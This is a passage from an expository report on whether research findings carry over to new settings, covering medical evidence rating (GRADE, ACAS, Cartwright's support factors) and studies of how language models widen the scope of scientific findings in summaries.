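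Cinelli and Pearl also try the method on three real trials of vitamin A for young children. About 1.1 percent of untreated children died in Aceh, Indonesia, and 4.6 percent in West Java. Using the Aceh trial and West Java's baseline, and assuming that vitamin A kills nobody, they predict that 3.3 percent of treated children in West Java would die, and the actual figure was 3.2 percent. If they had instead carried over the risk difference from Aceh, about 0.3 percentage points, they would have predicted 4.3 percent. This one success is modest support for the method. Cinelli and Pearl would expect it to fail where many children die of causes that vitamin A cannot prevent, because the derivation no longer holds there. Huitfeldt and colleagues reached the same restriction by a different argument.

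### How much results differ in practice

Medical trials on the same question often agree when their effects are expressed with a suitable measure. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk, and odds ratio* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several studies) from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. It measured disagreement with I², the percentage of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. With the most popular estimation method, I² was zero in about 56 percent of the analyses of risk ratios and odds ratios, and in 48 percent of those of risk differences. This fits the default assumption in GRADE, the system for rating medical evidence, that relative effects seldom differ between groups of patients. But an I² of zero is weak evidence of agreement when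 a meta-analysis contains only a few studies, and Zhao and colleagues present their comparison only as supporting evidence.

Psychologists have tested variation more directly by running the same experiment in many places. *Many Labs 2* retested 28 published findings in 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. About half of the samples took part in each experiment. Fifteen findings replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

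Most of the findings that failed seem to have failed everywhere, which suggests that differences between the original participants and the new ones don't explain those failures. If they did, the results should also have varied among the new samples, and they mostly didn't. Tests detected variation across settings in 11 of the 28 effects. Only one had a standard deviation across sites above 0.20, which the project counts as moderate, and eight others were at about 0.10.

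The low variation is only partly reassuring, because effects of zero tend to vary little. Most of the 11 effects that did vary were among the largest. The project also found little difference between Western, rich, democratic countries and others, but this comparison was exploratory and had limited power to detect one.

Political scientists found a similar pattern with effects that were real. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, took 27 survey experiments that had used nationally representative samples and repeated them with visibly unrepresentative samples recruited online, and the results corresponded closely. They attribute this to treatments that worked much the same way on everybody, though they found exceptions. (The abstract gives 101,745 survey responses. According to a 2026 list of corrections, *Errata*,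 the analyses used 69,599 observations, and no conclusion changes.) The effects in these experiments varied too little to matter much, though Breen and Pan may be strictly right to doubt that social scientists will find constant effects.

In survey experiments and laboratory replications, every participant reads the same words or does the same task, and the researchers measure the outcome soon afterwards. This limits what these studies can show about how much effects vary, because the treatment stays the same even when the people differ. A development programme depends on staff, suppliers and local markets, so more can change from place to place.

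Meager (2015), in *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, used a hierarchical model to combine seven randomized experiments. Such a model estimates both the average effect and how much the effect varies between sites. Access to small loans probably had a small positive effect, though a negative one remained possible. Pooling the data as if the effect were identical everywhere would have produced misleading "significant" results for two of the six outcomes. Nearly all the variation between sites came from the 27 percent of households that already ran a business. For the other households, the effect was much the same across the seven studies. According to *Understanding the Distributional Aspects of Microcredit Expansions* (2020), a later analysis by Meager found negligible effects on profits and spending for households below the 75th percentile across settings.

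Who runs a programme can matter as much as who receives it. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compared the results of many development programmes and found that effects varied a lot. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for the size of the study. In Kenya, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly varied whether an international charity or the government hired extra teachers on identical fixed-term contracts. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* reports that test scores rose significantly where the charity did the hiring but did not rise where the government did. Differences between the teachers explained little of this gap, and reweighting pupils by age or ability would not have predicted it. The government's version ran into delays and political opposition.

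### When caution is the mistake

Warning the Kenyan government that results may differ elsewhere would have been sensible, but the same warning would have been misplaced for most of the survey experiments that Coppock and colleagues repeated. A reviewer or language model should therefore start from a different expectation for each kind of claim and depart from it only for a reason. That a survey experiment's participants were American is a poor reason to doubt it if it has already given the same result in several dissimilar samples. A school programme, however, can reasonably be expected to achieve less when a ministry takes it over from a charity.

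The starting point can also differ between groups within a single body of evidence. A judge who knew Meager's results could be fairly confident that loans in an eighth country would do little for households without a business, but should be much less sure about households with one.

The obvious benchmark for any judge to beat is a forecast that the effect will not change. Anyone making that forecast still has to choose a measure, because an unchanged risk ratio and an unchanged risk difference are different predictions wherever baseline risks differ.

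## How medicine and policy judge whether evidence applies

Doctors and officials rarely have a selection diagram or enough data for a transport formula. They rely instead on published rules for rating evidence. The older rules mostly rank studies by their design.

### What evidence hierarchies rank

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of study by how much a reader should trust them. Textbooks often draw it as a pyramid. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, are at the top, followed by randomized trials, then non-randomized comparisons, with expert opinion at the bottom. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine publishes a similar ranking as numbered levels. In its 2011 version, a systematic review of randomized trials is level 1 evidence on whether a treatment helps, and reasoning from mechanisms is level 5.

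These rankings mostly reflect protection against bias, which is a matter of internal validity. The Oxford table allows users to lower a study's level if it doesn't match their question, but this rule appears only in a footnote. A Scottish guideline network gave its top grade to policies supported by at least one excellent trial or review that was "directly applicable to the target population". In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) finds that phrase surprisingly vague, given the network's detailed instructions for assessing trials.

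A study can therefore rank near the top and still be poor evidence for a particular patient. Surgeons can clear a narrowed carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, to prevent strokes. A randomized trial called ACAS tested the operation in people whose narrowing had caused no symptoms, and found that it cut the risk of a stroke within five years by about 5 percentage points. Rothwell (2005), in *External validity of randomised controlled trials*, attributes much of this benefit to the choice of surgeons. ACAS rejected 40 percent of the surgeons who applied and later barred some whose patients did badly. In ACAS, 0.14 percent of patients died from the operation, compared with 1.11 percent in 46 sets of surgical results published over the next five years. The rate of stroke or death from surgery was 1.5 percent in ACAS and 4.3 percent in comparable published results.

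A patient whose surgeon has a more typical record faces about 2.8 percentage points of extra risk, which would cancel over half of the five-point benefit. The randomization was sound, but most patients will not have a surgeon who would have qualified for ACAS.

### How GRADE handles a mismatch

GRADE starts from study design too, but reviewers can then adjust the rating. As Movsisyan, Dennis and colleagues (2018) describe in *Rating the quality of a body of evidence*, randomized trials start at high certainty and non-randomized studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs of unpublished studies, or indirectness. They can raise it for non-randomized studies, for instance if the effect is very large. Each outcome gets a final rating of high, moderate, low or very low. Over 100 organizations use GRADE, including the Scottish network,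 which has dropped its old grades. Policymakers have fewer such tools. Of the 17 rating systems that Movsisyan and colleagues found, only three were designed for education, criminology or international development.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the available evidence. A guide in the medical journal BMJ, *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), explains how to judge it:

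1. Write down the target PICO, meaning the population, intervention, comparison and outcome that the decision is about.
2. Compare each of the four with the studies as researchers actually carried them out. A trial that aimed for a broad mix of patients may have enrolled only low-risk ones.
3. For each substantial difference, judge how likely it is that the size of the effect would differ substantially too.
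4. If that is likely, lower the certainty by one level, or occasionally by two.

The third step is the hardest, and Guyatt and colleagues give users a starting point for it:

| Part of the question | Example of a mismatch | Likelihood of rating down |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The trials enrolled adults and the patients are children | Low |
| Intervention | Many participants stopped taking the drug | Intermediate |
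| Comparison | The trials used a placebo although an effective drug exists | Substantial |
| Outcome | The trials measured bone density instead of fractures | High |

Bone density is a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of an outcome patients care about. Surrogates can be badly misleading. Rothwell cites fluoride, which increased bone density in people with osteoporosis but also caused a major increase in fractures. Guyatt and colleagues usually lower the rating of evidence quality by two levels only when the evidence relies on surrogates.

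GRADE assumes by default that relative effects seldom differ between groups of patients, so ordinary differences in age, ethnic background or other illnesses do not usually justify rating down the certainty of the evidence.

GRADE separates indirectness from inconsistency according to what data exist. If trials have enrolled both younger and older people, reviewers can compare the results and test whether age matters. A difference between the two groups would be inconsistency. If nearly all the participants were young and the question is about older people, the problem is indirectness. Reviewers can't compare the groups, so they have to reason from biology or from similar conditions, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure.

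The same trial can also be direct evidence for one person and indirect for another. Researchers in Norway, Poland and Sweden invited some people, chosen at random from over 84,000, to have a colonoscopy, which looks for bowel cancer. Only a third of those invited in Poland took part, compared with just over 60 percent in Norway. The invitation reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18 percent, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. An official deciding whether to send invitations needs this figure, but someone deciding whether to accept one needs to know the effect of the colonoscopy itself. An analysis of the Norwegian data estimated that having the colonoscopy reduced the risk by 45 percent, or about 6 cases per 1,000. This estimate fits the second decision better, but it is more open to bias because people chose whether to take part.

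Reviewers can sometimes ignore a mismatch if they know which way it pushes the result. Kidney cancer trials compared sunitinib and related newer drugs with an older drug, interferon-alfa, and allowed patients who got worse on interferon to switch. Switching should have made the two groups' results more alike, yet patients who started on the newer drugs still did better. Reviewers therefore don't need to rate down the conclusion that the newer drugs are better, even for a reader who wants to know what would have happened without switching.

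### The antibodies and omicron

A change in population can determine whether a finding still applies, even if the patients seem the same. In 2020 and 2021, randomized trials showed that two antibody treatments, sotrovimab and a combination of casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths from Covid-19. The World Health Organization recommended both. The antibodies bind to the spike protein on the surface of the virus. Omicron and its descendants had an altered spike protein, and the antibodies neutralized them much less well in laboratory tests.

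In GRADE's terms, the target population had changed from people infected with the earlier viruses to people infected with the new variants. No trial had tested the antibodies against the new variants, so the guideline panel had to judge from laboratory results whether the effect would differ. It decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence and that the antibodies were very unlikely to work, and it strongly recommended against them. Lower certainty about the benefit would not have justified this advice on its own, but the panel also had evidence that the effect had weakened.

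Laboratory evidence deserved more weight here, where it suggested that a drug would fail, than it does when it suggests that a drug will work. An antibody that cannot bind to the virus fails at a step that everything else depends on, whereas a drug that succeeds in the laboratory may still fail at a later step in a patient. Guyatt and colleagues point to hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, two older drugs that attracted misguided enthusiasm as Covid-19 treatments on the basis of indirect evidence.

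They also criticize guideline panels that ignore indirect evidence. A panel may say there is no evidence for a treatment in children when there are trials in adults. In one of their examples, reviewers were estimating how much more dialysis patients would bleed with a mechanical heart valve, which requires long-term blood thinners, than with a valve made from animal tissue. Direct studies gave only very low certainty about one kind of bleeding. Five randomized trials in other patients showed that the blood thinner warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. The reviewers lowered their certainty in these trials by one level, to moderate, which was still two levels above the direct evidence.

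### Rothwell's objection

Rothwell complained in 2005 that funders, journals, regulators and researchers all neglected external validity and left doctors to judge it for themselves. Drug regulators did not require a trial's patients to resemble ordinary patients, and doctors often could not check whether they did. One review covered trials important enough for the US National Institutes of Health to have sent doctors an alert about them. The trials had 31 eligibility criteria on average, of which the main reports gave 63 percent and the alerts gave 19 percent. GRADE has since made applicability a routine question for guideline writers, but they still cannot compare populations if researchers have not described them.

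Rothwell's examples also show how easily a PICO can leave out a difference that matters. A European trial tested carotid surgery in people with recent symptoms. Among those with severe narrowing, surgery lowered the five-year risk of stroke or operative death by 23.6 points at centres that enrolled patients soon after their symptoms, but by only 6.2 points at slower centres. Patients with moderate narrowing showed a similar gap, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The operation has to come soon after symptoms to prevent most strokes. The typical delay was three weeks in Belgium and the Netherlands and over two months in Britain. A reviewer who wrote only "patients with symptoms and severe narrowing" would have treated these countries as equivalent.

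Another pair of trials gave warfarin to people at risk of a second stroke. Patients in one trial had an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation), and those in the other had a normal rhythm. Doctors would not expect heart rhythm to affect the drug's safety. Yet after adjustment for recorded differences, bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common among the patients with a normal rhythm. The estimate is very imprecise (interval 2.4 to 250), but even the low end is a large difference. Guyatt and colleagues suggest that a drug's side effects are often similar whatever the illness, so reviewers need to rate down evidence of harm only once or not at all. The warfarin trials are a reason to check this each time, but they do not disprove it. The comparison covers only patients on the drug, and warfarin might still multiply the risk of bleeding by the same factor in both groups.

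To help doctors judge whether a trial's results apply to their patients, Rothwell drew up a checklist of 39 items, including the country, the choice of surgeons and the length of follow-up. In a later paper, *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Rothwell, 2006), he adds that knowing how patients came to be in a trial is often more informative than a table of their characteristics. He also warns that trials with broad entry criteria are not automatically easier to apply, because an average across very different hospitals may describe none of them well.

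### What has to be in place

A checklist doesn't show which items matter in a given case. Cartwright, a philosopher of science, makes the same complaint about a study of an American housing experiment. According to the study, its results should be extrapolated only to families with similar homes, circumstances and motives for moving. Cartwright calls this list a potpourri and asks why it leaves out where the cities were.

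Cartwright starts instead from an equation for how the outcome comes about:

`outcome = a + b × treatment + w`

Here `w` covers other causes that add to the outcome. The treatment's effect, `b`, varies from person to person because it depends on support factors, the things a treatment needs to work. For example, a tutor can achieve little with pupils who do not turn up. As with age in the tutoring example, the average effect in a trial depends on the mix of support factors among its participants. Cartwright adds that officials should look for or create the helpful combinations of support factors rather than try to copy the trial's mix, because some combinations in it may have helped a great deal and others may have done harm.

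Cartwright's main example is a nutrition project in Bangladesh, modelled on one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Both projects provided extra food and taught mothers how to feed their children better. Malnutrition fell significantly in Tamil Nadu. In Bangladesh, Save the Children found after six years that malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as elsewhere, even though carers in those areas knew more about nutrition.

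Part of the explanation is that families in Bangladesh often gave the child the project's food instead of the usual meal, which then went to someone else. Mothers also had less control over food than the planners assumed, because men did the shopping in rural areas, and mothers-in-law ran the household when they lived with the couple. The food and the lessons therefore played a different causal role than in Tamil Nadu, where the food was additional and the person who attended the lessons could act on them. In both places, it might be true that children benefit from additional food when the person in charge of it knows what they need and puts them first. To use this principle in Bangladesh, planners had to find out who controlled a family's food.

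The example is less clear-cut than this account suggests. The Tamil Nadu evaluation that Cartwright cites attributed half to three-quarters of the improvement to the project and other nutrition programmes together, so the project's own share is uncertain. For Bangladesh, the World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* (2005), which Howard White prepared, lists several failings unrelated to mothers-in-law. The project turned away some malnourished children and fed others who were probably well nourished. Many mothers whose children received food said they had received no advice, and many who knew the advice lacked the money or time to follow it. White estimated that a rice ration would have saved lives at half the project's cost. His comparison implies that the project had some benefit, whereas Save the Children found none.

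Even so, planners could have discovered the household problem in advance from anthropologists' published work, which is where White learned about the role of mothers-in-law. Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie have since written a practical guide that advises policymakers to ask what causal role a policy played where it worked, and whether it can play that role in the new place, with the support factors it needs. The economist Angus Deaton, who has also written with Cartwright, wants evaluators to investigate why projects work and in what contexts. Mexico's Progresa programme, for example, paid mothers on condition that they used clinics and sent their children to school, but according to its founder, some of the countries that wanted to copy it did not have the clinics.

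### The case for trials from elsewhere

Rothwell and Cartwright both want to keep trials, and Rothwell's own evidence shows that a hospital's records can give the wrong answer about a treatment even when they match its patients perfectly. In the European carotid trial, 62 patients assigned to surgery never had it because a surgeon or anaesthetist thought them too frail. Rothwell compared them with the patients who did have the operation, as someone with only hospital records might do. In that comparison, surgery appeared to cut the odds of stroke or death by more than half, and by about two-thirds after adjustment for recorded differences. The randomized comparison of all the patients showed no overall benefit. Rothwell admits that the first comparison is contrived, but the frail patients looked much like the others in their records, so adjustment could not correct the error.

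Besides opposing a reliance on purely local evidence, Bates and Glennerster deny that every place needs its own trial, or that a programme must succeed a fixed number of times before a government adopts it. They recommend four steps:

1. Break the theory behind the programme into its parts.
2. Check whether the local conditions it requires are present.
3. Assess the evidence for the general behaviour it relies on.
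4. Find out whether local organizations can deliver it.

Only one rigorous trial, in India, had tested incentives such as lentils for parents who vaccinate their children. Officials considering such incentives in another country can also use evidence on each part of the theory behind them. The theory requires only that parents can reach a clinic, do not oppose vaccines, and fail to finish the schedule because of small costs. In the Indian communities, 78 percent of children received at least one vaccine without any incentive, so poor access and opposition to vaccines were not the main obstacles. They can check existing data for the same pattern in their own country. For the effect of small costs, they can draw on more than half a dozen trials of other preventive health products in five countries.

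This is close to what Cartwright recommends, but she and the defenders of trials disagree about what to assume where evidence is lacking. Bates and Glennerster expect people's underlying behaviour to carry over more readily than particular programmes do. Cartwright suspects that few principles of behaviour hold so widely, and argues that even when a trial measures a stable relationship, it cannot show that the relationship is stable. Trials in several dissimilar places can help to show stability, so the claim about small costs is better supported than most.

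Whether a program can be delivered locally is harder to settle by argument. If Sierra Leone's clinics could not hand out food, Bates and Glennerster would say that local implementation had failed and that the Indian finding about incentives might still generalize. That distinction is reasonable for a researcher, but a health ministry would have spent its money without vaccinating more children, so its forecast has to include the chance that delivery fails. The Kenyan government's trouble with contract teachers illustrates this risk.

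### Writing the judgment down

Williams (2018), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, traces a policy from its activities to its final outcomes and looks for the assumptions about the setting that each step depends on. A good written judgment combines this with the comparison of PICOs. The writer states the target question, including the comparison and the measure, and describes the studies as they were actually carried out. The writer then identifies the differences that could change the effect and explains how, and in which direction, each would change it. Mentioning obvious differences that should not matter shows readers that the writer considered them. The conclusion should give an estimate or a range, how certain it is, and what further information would change it. A reader who disagrees can then point to the step that is wrong, which they couldn't do if given only a rating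 of "moderate" or a warning that results may vary.

For someone considering carotid surgery without symptoms, such a judgment might read:

> In ACAS, surgery prevented about five strokes per 100 patients over five years. You resemble the patients in that trial, and living in a different country should not matter, but your surgeon's record does. In the trial, 1.5 in every 100 patients had a stroke or died because of the operation. Elsewhere the figure was about 4.3, and at that rate surgery would prevent roughly two strokes per 100 patients like you. The benefit would be smaller still if drug treatment has improved since the trial. It would help to ask for your surgeon's own results before you decide, and whether a neurologist checked them, because surgeons tend to record fewer strokes when they assess their own patients.

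## Whether models keep a finding's stated scope

The advice about carotid surgery depends on knowing that ACAS chose its surgeons carefully. A patient who read a summary without that detail would have no reason to ask about their own surgeon's record. Reporting a result without overstating its scope should be the easiest of the four tasks, since it requires no knowledge of the new setting.

Here is an invented finding from the tutoring trial in city A, followed by a widened version:

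> Among struggling readers in city A, pupils who had a tutor for a year scored 4.4 points higher on average than pupils who had ordinary lessons.

> Tutoring improves children's reading, and schools should offer it.

The second version has three features that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for in language models' summaries. It uses a generic, a statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75 percent", so it could refer to some children or to all of them. It uses the present tense, whereas "scored" refers only to the pupils in the trial. It also gives advice, which the researchers may have deliberately avoided.

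### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee used 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and tested the newest in March 2025. Two researchers checked the texts for the three features and counted a text as having a generalized conclusion if its results had at least one. A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, repeated the check on 100 texts and mostly agreed.

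Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. The table gives the percentage of summaries of those abstracts that had one. (OpenAI makes the GPT models, Meta makes Llama, Anthropic makes Claude, and DeepSeek is a Chinese company's model.)

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
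| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

The study's best-known result is that three models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Each figure is a model's percentage minus the 20 percent of abstracts that already had a generalized conclusion. The lowest is DeepSeek with the simple request (46 − 20), and the highest is Llama 3.3 with the request for accuracy (93 − 20). Models sometimes narrowed a claim instead, but the six newer ones did this in only 2 to 5 percent of summaries after a simple request.

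For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad generalizations. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did, and their pooled odds of containing such generalizations were 4.85 times those of the expert summaries (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The odds ratio varied widely by model, from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek.

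Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that the models were "five times more likely" to oversimplify than experts. Peters and Chin-Yee use similar words, but the figure is an odds ratio, which overstates how much more likely an outcome is when that outcome is common. Llama 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39 against the original abstracts, but generalized conclusions were only about four and a half times as frequent in its summaries (89 percent against 20 percent).

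Telling models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). The percentage of generalized conclusions rose most for DeepSeek and fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. The instruction also contained nothing about scope, so a model could follow it and still write "tutoring improves reading". Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step had no clear effect overall.

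Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, except that ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee highlight Claude as staying close to the originals because none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts. But generalized conclusions were twice as common in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries as in the abstracts, and a test with 100 abstracts may have been too small to confirm a difference of that size. The comparison between older and newer models is also imperfect because the researchers used most of the newer ones through public websites, whose settings the companies do not fully disclose.

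### What the measure counts

In practice, the measure depends on tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and advice nearly always is. In Peters and Chin-Yee's detailed breakdown for four older models, the number of overgeneralizations always equals the number of summaries that moved from the past to the present tense. Advice hardly contributed. After a simple request, those models added advice to 19 of 800 summaries and removed it from 30.

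A change of tense can be trivial. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" but kept both the patients and the comparison with people who had no surgery, and the researchers still listed this as an overgeneralization. Llama 3.3 made a more serious change when it summarized a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them, omitting the doses, the duration and the placebo, and adding "safe", which was not in the original conclusion.

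The measure can also miss cases where a summary widens a finding's scope. "Tutored children scored higher in reading" would probably pass because it is in the past tense, even though it omits that the children were struggling readers in one city.

Readers probably don't notice tense. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025), readers judged generic and past-tense headlines to be equally generalizable, though they saw a slight difference when a headline included the word "some". If that holds for summaries, a model that changes "reduced" to "reduces" does little to mislead readers.

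Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether any of the broader claims were true. A sentence that is broader than its source misreports that source, but other studies may support the claim. For example, Utrecht University's press article about the study is headlined *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a present-tense generalization from ten models. Under the study's rules, that sentence would count against a summary, whether or not it is true of chatbots in general.

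### How people and models read general claims

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) later compared how people and models interpret findings from psychology and medicine when these are worded as generics, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". The study included 432 people, 240 of whom had graduate or professional degrees, and 50 separate chats each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. One of their ratings was how widely a finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

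On this scale, psychologists rated the generic findings 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. Putting a finding in the past tense widened the gap between the models and laypeople. Both models also rated the generic findings as more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by one point.

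These ratings cannot be checked against correct answers. One of the 18 findings was that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, and a reader who knows the many trials of statins could reasonably give it a high rating. DeepSeek often cited related research to justify its ratings, and Peters and colleagues accept that the models' higher ratings may sometimes be right. They also could not fully separate how broad a sentence sounded from how broadly the rater expected the finding to hold. The study therefore shows that the two models differ from specialists, but not whether the models or the specialists are closer to the truth.

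Peters and colleagues asked people and ChatGPT-5 how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized treatment effect. Of the people who chose an option, 64 percent preferred "this study suggests" and 6 percent preferred a bare generic, which is a general claim with no qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52 percent of its chats, often on the grounds that it was clearer for non-experts.

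### What a summary is for

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the error rate depends on what people want from a summary. Abstracts in elite journals are brief and cautious, so almost any explanation of what a result means will go beyond them. Researchers also generalize in their discussion sections, often further than the models did. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee usefully measured how closely summaries follow a text but did not show that the summaries distort the evidence.

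In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussions. A medical abstract may therefore overstate a finding before any model summarizes it.

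Peters and Chin-Yee accept that the public wants to know what results mean for them now, and that broad claims are fine when the evidence supports them. But they worry that researchers may have limited a claim for good reason, and that doctors who rely on the summary could give a treatment to patients it does not suit. They regard any broadening of a text's claims as a fault when someone has asked only for a summary.

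That stricter standard is the right one for anyone who has to apply a finding somewhere else. The school board in city B needs to know the pupils' ages and how long the tutoring lasted, and "tutoring improves reading" leaves out both. The board may also want an opinion on whether the result will carry over. A model can meet both needs by reporting the finding as stated and then giving the wider conclusion as its own inference, with reasons the board can check.

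### Why models widen claims

Models may learn the habit from scientific writing. *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) reports that generic language is common in psychology articles and that readers consider it more important than specific language. But 80 of the 100 medical abstracts had no generalized conclusion, and models often added one anyway, so they were not just copying the text in front of them. They could still have picked up the habit from other texts during training.

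Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect that fine-tuning on human preferences leads models to widen claims. In this training, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Raters may like answers that sound confident and apply to everyone. Earlier research they cite found that such training can make models overconfident or less inclined to hedge, which is related to overstating a finding's scope but not the same. They also point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, widened claims less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one model and a preview may already have had plenty of preference training.

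Neither explanation accounts for Claude's better results, since Anthropic's models presumably learned from much the same literature and the company has the same reasons to please its users. A more direct test would compare summaries from one model before and after preference training, but Peters and Chin-Yee tested only finished products.

The later study suggests a third possibility, that models write generics because they treat them as especially credible. ChatGPT-5's results fit this explanation, but DeepSeek's do not. DeepSeek rated generic findings as even more widely applicable than ChatGPT-5 did, yet it chose the bare generic in only 4 percent of its chats.

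### Models from 2026, and what reduces widening

Peters and Chin-Yee propose five remedies:

1. Set the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to zero.
2. Avoid prompts that tell the model not to be inaccurate.
3. Use Claude or an older model.
4. Have developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense.
5. Test models with the study's own coding method.

The first suggestion, setting the model's temperature to zero, has the best evidence. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at zero than at 0.7, though many chat websites do not let users change the setting. The third is out of date because it rests on models from 2025 and earlier. The fourth, asking for the past tense, would almost guarantee a good score on the study's measure but might not help readers, since Peters and colleagues found that laypeople still read past-tense findings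 much more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Asking the model to name the people studied is more promising, because it gives readers the information they need to judge how far a finding applies.

There is little direct evidence on whether later models still widen claims in this way. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of widening did not reliably appear. Grawitch notes that this check is only anecdotal because it covered one article.

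Two larger studies tested 2026 models on other tasks. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined long reports that models wrote after searching for sources. For each main conclusion, one program gathered supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant a material overstatement. The percentage of conclusions at that level, across four sets of questions, was:

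| System | Conclusions that materially overstated the evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6 | 23–32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 | 45–60% |
| DR Tulu and QUEST (open research agents) | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These rates include overstated certainty and conclusions combined from separate findings, as well as widened scope. They may also be somewhat high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the material overstatements the scoring model flagged. Still, the ranking is a reason not to assume that Claude remains the safest choice, at least for this kind of report.

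*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The researchers asked 14 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to answer clinical questions from four guidelines and support every claim with an exact quotation. Of the claims that had a quotation, only about 1 to 4 percent applied to a wider population than the quotation did. The task left less room for widening, since guidelines already consist of general recommendations. The true figure may also be higher, because the researchers gave each faulty claim only one label. Most faulty claims were labelled as containing details missing from the quotation, and some of these could also have widened the population.

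A second model does not reliably catch claims that go beyond a finding's stated scope. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of how well models turn research papers into policy briefs, leading models of the time often accepted overstated claims as fully supported.

Singha Roy and colleagues had more success by changing what the writing model read. Sonnet 5 had opened only 2 percent of the documents it cited, and Luna 19 percent, so the models may never have seen many of the limitations. When the researchers gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, material overstatements fell from 61 to 25 percent of conclusions for Sonnet 5 and from 29 to 12 percent for Luna. The documents or the instructions alone had a much smaller effect. The new reports were 30 to 40 percent longer. In the examples the researchers examined, the new reports often kept the main message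 and restored the missing limits.

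## Whether models match evidence to the question asked

Even when a summary keeps every limit of a finding, readers still have to judge whether the evidence bears on their own question, and how strongly. The school board in city B has to do this even if it knows that the trial covered struggling readers in city A. The trial is strong evidence about tutoring and reading scores in city A, weaker evidence about reading scores in city B, and hardly any evidence about mathematics in either city. The quality of the trial is the same in all three cases, so nobody can judge how strong the evidence is for each question by inspecting the trial alone.

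A model can appear to match evidence to the question asked when it is only reacting to whether a result sounds favourable, or rating how well the researchers did the study. Both shortcuts often produce the right answer on an ordinary test, because the evidence and the question usually change together from one item to the next.

### One result, two questions

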